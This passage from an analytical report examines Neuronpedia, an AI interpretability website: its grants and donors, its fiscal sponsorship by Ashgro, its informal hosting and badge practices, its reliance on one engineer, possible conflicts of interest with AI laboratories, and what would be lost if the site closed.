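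The three known grants total $160,500, well short of one year of that budget. The site has been running for more than three years, so most of its money must have come from the other supporters or from Lin.

The best-documented grant is from late 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a panel to recommend grants for a wealthy donor to make, in this case Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $133,000 for Decode Research. Of this, $86,000 came from the round's main panel and $47,000 from a calculation that averaged the views of all twelve panellists.

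The "$20,000" in brackets beside the total was more likely an advance on the $133,000 than extra money, though the footnote could be read as meaning the latter. In seven of the listed grants, the bracketed figure is larger than the recommendation. The differences add up to about $0.85 million, the same sum the fund reports paying in advance beyond its recommendations.

Two later grants came through Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that made Gemma Scope. One paid only for the computing Decode Research needed to generate and label 40 million Gemma Scope feature pages. Decode Research had finished about 20% when it applied. Its Manifund application describes the amount only as agreed in advance. Nanda had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. The other grant brought in Chanin, who had worked on the feature absorption paper. Nanda wrote on Manifund that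 he had asked Chanin to apply and had funded the request in full.

Less is known about the remaining supporters. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* was a $10 million programme for research on making very capable AI systems safe. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* describes a fund that pools money from several donors and has raised more than $30 million. Open Philanthropy and Anthropic appear as supporters on Neuronpedia's home page in late 2026, but not in the acknowledgements that Lin published in March 2025. They may have started supporting it later, although those acknowledgements also left out Manifund. "Support" could mean free computing or staff time as well as money.

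### Decode Research and Ashgro

Decode Research builds and runs Neuronpedia, but its grants go to Ashgro, a US charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor by lending the project its legal and tax status. Many charitable funds can give money only to registered charities, and setting one up is slow and expensive for a team of two or three. Ashgro specialises in AI safety projects and handles their accounts, grants, expenses and staffing. It typically keeps 5% to 10% of a project's income, which would be between $6,650 and $13,300 of the $133,000 grant.

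Sponsorship can also change who is legally in charge of a project. *How to accelerate your new EA organization with fiscal sponsorship* describes a common arrangement, known as Model A, in which the sponsor employs the project's staff and has ultimate control of its assets and debts. Ashgro says it houses projects inside its own charity, and Tallinn's grant named Ashgro as the recipient, both of which fit this model. If Decode Research has a Model A agreement, Ashgro has final authority over its money and contracts.

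That helps guard against misuse of donations. It is unlikely to affect which features the site shows or whether a label is right, because those are research decisions and Ashgro's services are administrative. Decode Research could have a board or advisory group for such decisions, but Neuronpedia's terms and home page don't mention either, or a charter.

### Getting onto the site, and getting featured

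A researcher who wants Neuronpedia to host a set of features starts by filling out a short form. In *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024), the team said the form helps it estimate how much work each request would take and decide what to do first. It could prioritize requests if many people had SAEs for the same model or used the same new method.

Since 2025, contributors have been able to do more of the work themselves, either by writing the code for a new kind of page and asking Neuronpedia to merge it into the public site, or by generating data with its export tools and sending it for upload. Neuronpedia also requests specific contributions, such as in July 2026, when it invited people to contribute Jacobian lenses for larger models and for model families it lacked. In each case the team still decides what goes online.

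Of the 37 releases listed on the home page, nine have a "Featured" badge, three have "Community", one has "Beta" and 24 have no badge. Neuronpedia does not explain its criteria for the badges. The team does not seem to use "Featured" for its own work, since its large collection of neurons has a "Community" badge and Chanin's five collections of SAEs have none.

Neuronpedia's terms of use mostly cover visitors' behaviour. Neuronpedia can ban people who abuse others, send spam or manipulate votes on explanations, and it decides what counts as harmful. Visitors can email to have their own data deleted. The terms don't guarantee that anything on the site is correct, and they have no rules for correcting a label, recording that a label has changed, or removing a release. Someone who finds a wrong label can add a better one, vote, or report the problem on GitHub, where the team keeps its code,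 but Neuronpedia doesn't have to act on any of these.

The team announced two plans in 2024 that come closest to a hosting policy. It planned to consult other interpretability researchers before being the first to publish a method or releasing anything well beyond the state of the art, because such work might also help people build dangerous systems. It also hoped to show quality measurements for every SAE on the site. The team has partly carried out the second plan, since Neuronpedia now has a section for SAE evaluations and features SAE Bench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs. It has not published an account of any consultation with other researchers.

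Informal rules have advantages for a small research site. Neuronpedia added several new methods within weeks or months of their invention, and a committee would have slowed this down. The lack of formal rules matters more now that papers and benchmarks use the site as a reference. There is no policy to consult when a feature cited in a paper gets a new label or when a researcher's release never gets a badge.

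### One engineer and a small circle of donors

The biggest practical risk is that Neuronpedia still depends heavily on Lin. Its application for the Gemma Scope grant named Bloom, Tigges and Lin. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Tigges works at Goodfire. When Tigges left, Nanda regretted losing the main person with a research background. The terms of use list Lin as the site's primary contributor, and the code is in his personal GitHub account. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counted 72 open issues there in April 2026, a category that includes feature requests as well as faults.

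Neuronpedia has become less of a one-person project since 2024. Chanin contributes research expertise and new SAEs, and the January 2026 update by Chanin and colleagues had five named authors, including researchers from partner projects. Outside contributions to SAELens, the training library, surged in mid-2026. AI coding agents also make the work easier for someone else to take over. When Lin released the code in 2025, he reported that Claude Code had built a small steering app from Neuronpedia's components after a single prompt.

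But these contributors mostly add to the site or its libraries. Neuronpedia has not published a plan for who would pay the cloud bills, repair the servers and answer researchers' requests if Lin became ill or took another job.

The donors are also not fully independent of each other. Open Philanthropy matched other people's donations to the Long-Term Future Fund two to one, though Zhang and colleagues say the fund has tried to distance itself from Open Philanthropy since August 2023. Tallinn's 2024 round included $90,000 for Manifund. If these funders all lost interest in interpretability, Neuronpedia could lose several sources of money at once. By 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund had already become somewhat stricter about interpretability grants because it believed other funders were paying for more of this research.

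Support from AI companies makes Neuronpedia less dependent on charitable funds. The early record is encouraging, since the site survived the 2024 funding gap and has kept finding new supporters. Lin was willing to cover a small server bill for a while, but he could not be expected to do the same for a site with dozens of models and several terabytes of data.

### Laboratories as funders, partners and subjects

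Three AI companies have several roles at once:

| Company | Support | Work on the site | Models that visitors can study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Named as a supporter | Jacobian lens, attribution graphs, HeadVis and others | Saved graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Google DeepMind | Grants arranged by Nanda, not described as company money | Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma |
| OpenAI | A grant from its Superalignment programme | Weight-sparse transformers and a GPT-2 SAE | GPT-2 and gpt-oss-20b |

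Seven of the nine featured releases come from Anthropic, researchers in its fellowship programme, or Google DeepMind. The people running a site in this position might give their partners' methods more prominence than the methods deserve, or hesitate to publish results that embarrass those partners. They might do so without any pressure, to stay on good terms with the people who supply the site's most popular tools.

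Lin's application for the Gemma Scope grant is a small example of how this can happen. The application was short on detail, and when Chen asked for more, Lin explained that he had worried about revealing something Google DeepMind might want kept private. He then realised that the project was already public, added the details, and agreed that funders should have them. No harm came of it, but Lin had been cautious on Google's behalf even though, as far as the exchange shows, nobody there had asked for secrecy.

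There is better evidence against the suspicion than for it. Neuronpedia hosts the data from AxBench, even though SAEs, the method behind most of the site's pages, did badly in it. The report on circuits that Lin co-wrote with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind describes serious faults in attribution graphs. Neuronpedia also invited visitors to break Anthropic's cap on the Assistant Axis. Because most of the hosted models have public weights, critics can test them elsewhere.

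The badges also have an innocent explanation. The large laboratories have the money to train features for many layers of many models, and few university groups could match Gemma Scope 2, so a fair editor might have chosen much the same list. But without published criteria or funding amounts, outsiders can't tell fair selection from favouritism. They also can't see which releases Neuronpedia turned down. Funding notes on the release pages would cost almost nothing and would help readers judge.

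Claude is the hardest model for outsiders to check because only Anthropic can generate new graphs of it. If Anthropic published an unrepresentative selection, Neuronpedia's visitors could not correct it.

### If the site closed

Researchers cite Neuronpedia pages in papers, so its closure would affect finished work. The code is the safest part because its MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and reuse it, even commercially, as long as they keep the copyright notice. By April 2026, other GitHub users had made 98 copies of it.

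However, the code takes up only about 24 megabytes, while Neuronpedia's data fills more than five terabytes. The team publishes that data for download, and Decode Research's donation page describes it as MIT-licensed too. A volunteer could store it all on one large hard drive. But the public files are in Neuronpedia's own cloud storage, so the data could disappear along with the site unless someone else has downloaded a recent copy.

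| Part of the site | Could a copy restore it? |
|---|---|
| Feature pages and labels | Yes, as they were on the date of the last copy |
| Test box and steering | Yes, with enough GPUs and the models' weights, which have their own licences |
| Attribution graphs saved by visitors | Certain only for graphs that someone has downloaded |
| Private searches and steering results | Probably not, because other visitors can't browse them |
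| User accounts | No, because exports leave out email addresses |
| Links in published papers | Only if the new owner also controls the neuronpedia.org address |

It is unclear whether the export tools cover attribution graphs. In March 2025, about two months before Neuronpedia added the graphs, Lin described the tools as covering activations, explanations and metadata. A saved link would still contain a visitor's groups and names, but without the underlying graph file, those groups and names would be attached only to a list of feature numbers.

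Some losses could be partly repaired. Decode Research keeps SAEs on Hugging Face, a separate site for sharing models, so other people could regenerate the feature pages for those SAEs. The new labels would differ from the old ones, even with the same method, because language models rarely write the same description twice. A paper that quoted an old label would no longer match its source.

Self-hosting protects a research group's own work well because the group can keep its features, labels and pages on its own machines. But Lin also let new users connect their copies to Neuronpedia's public demonstration database and model servers, and those copies would lose their data and live tests if the servers shut down.

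Links are the least protected part. Goodfire's page for the joint circuits report, *The Circuits Research Landscape* by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, lists the authors and redirects to Neuronpedia. If the Neuronpedia address stopped working, readers who followed Goodfire's link would find nothing, even if a complete copy existed elsewhere. The surest protection would be for a university library or another archive to keep regular copies and agree to take over the address.

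### Venture funding and laboratories' own viewers

Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, dated April 2025, reported $50 million from private investors, including Menlo Ventures, less than a year after the company began. The round was 200 times Lin's 2024 budget. It paid for research and for Ember, a platform Goodfire was developing with paying customers.

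More money did not make Goodfire's public tools last longer. The company has withdrawn its Llama demo and API, but its openly released SAE for Llama 3.3 70B remained available on Neuronpedia. A company with investors has good reason to close a free service that no longer helps its business. Venture funding also doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because Anthropic invested in Goodfire in that round.

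A laboratory that runs its own viewer can easily pay for it and can show features from a model whose weights are secret, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 Sonnet. The laboratory also decides which features to publish, writes or commissions the labels, and controls how long the pages stay online.
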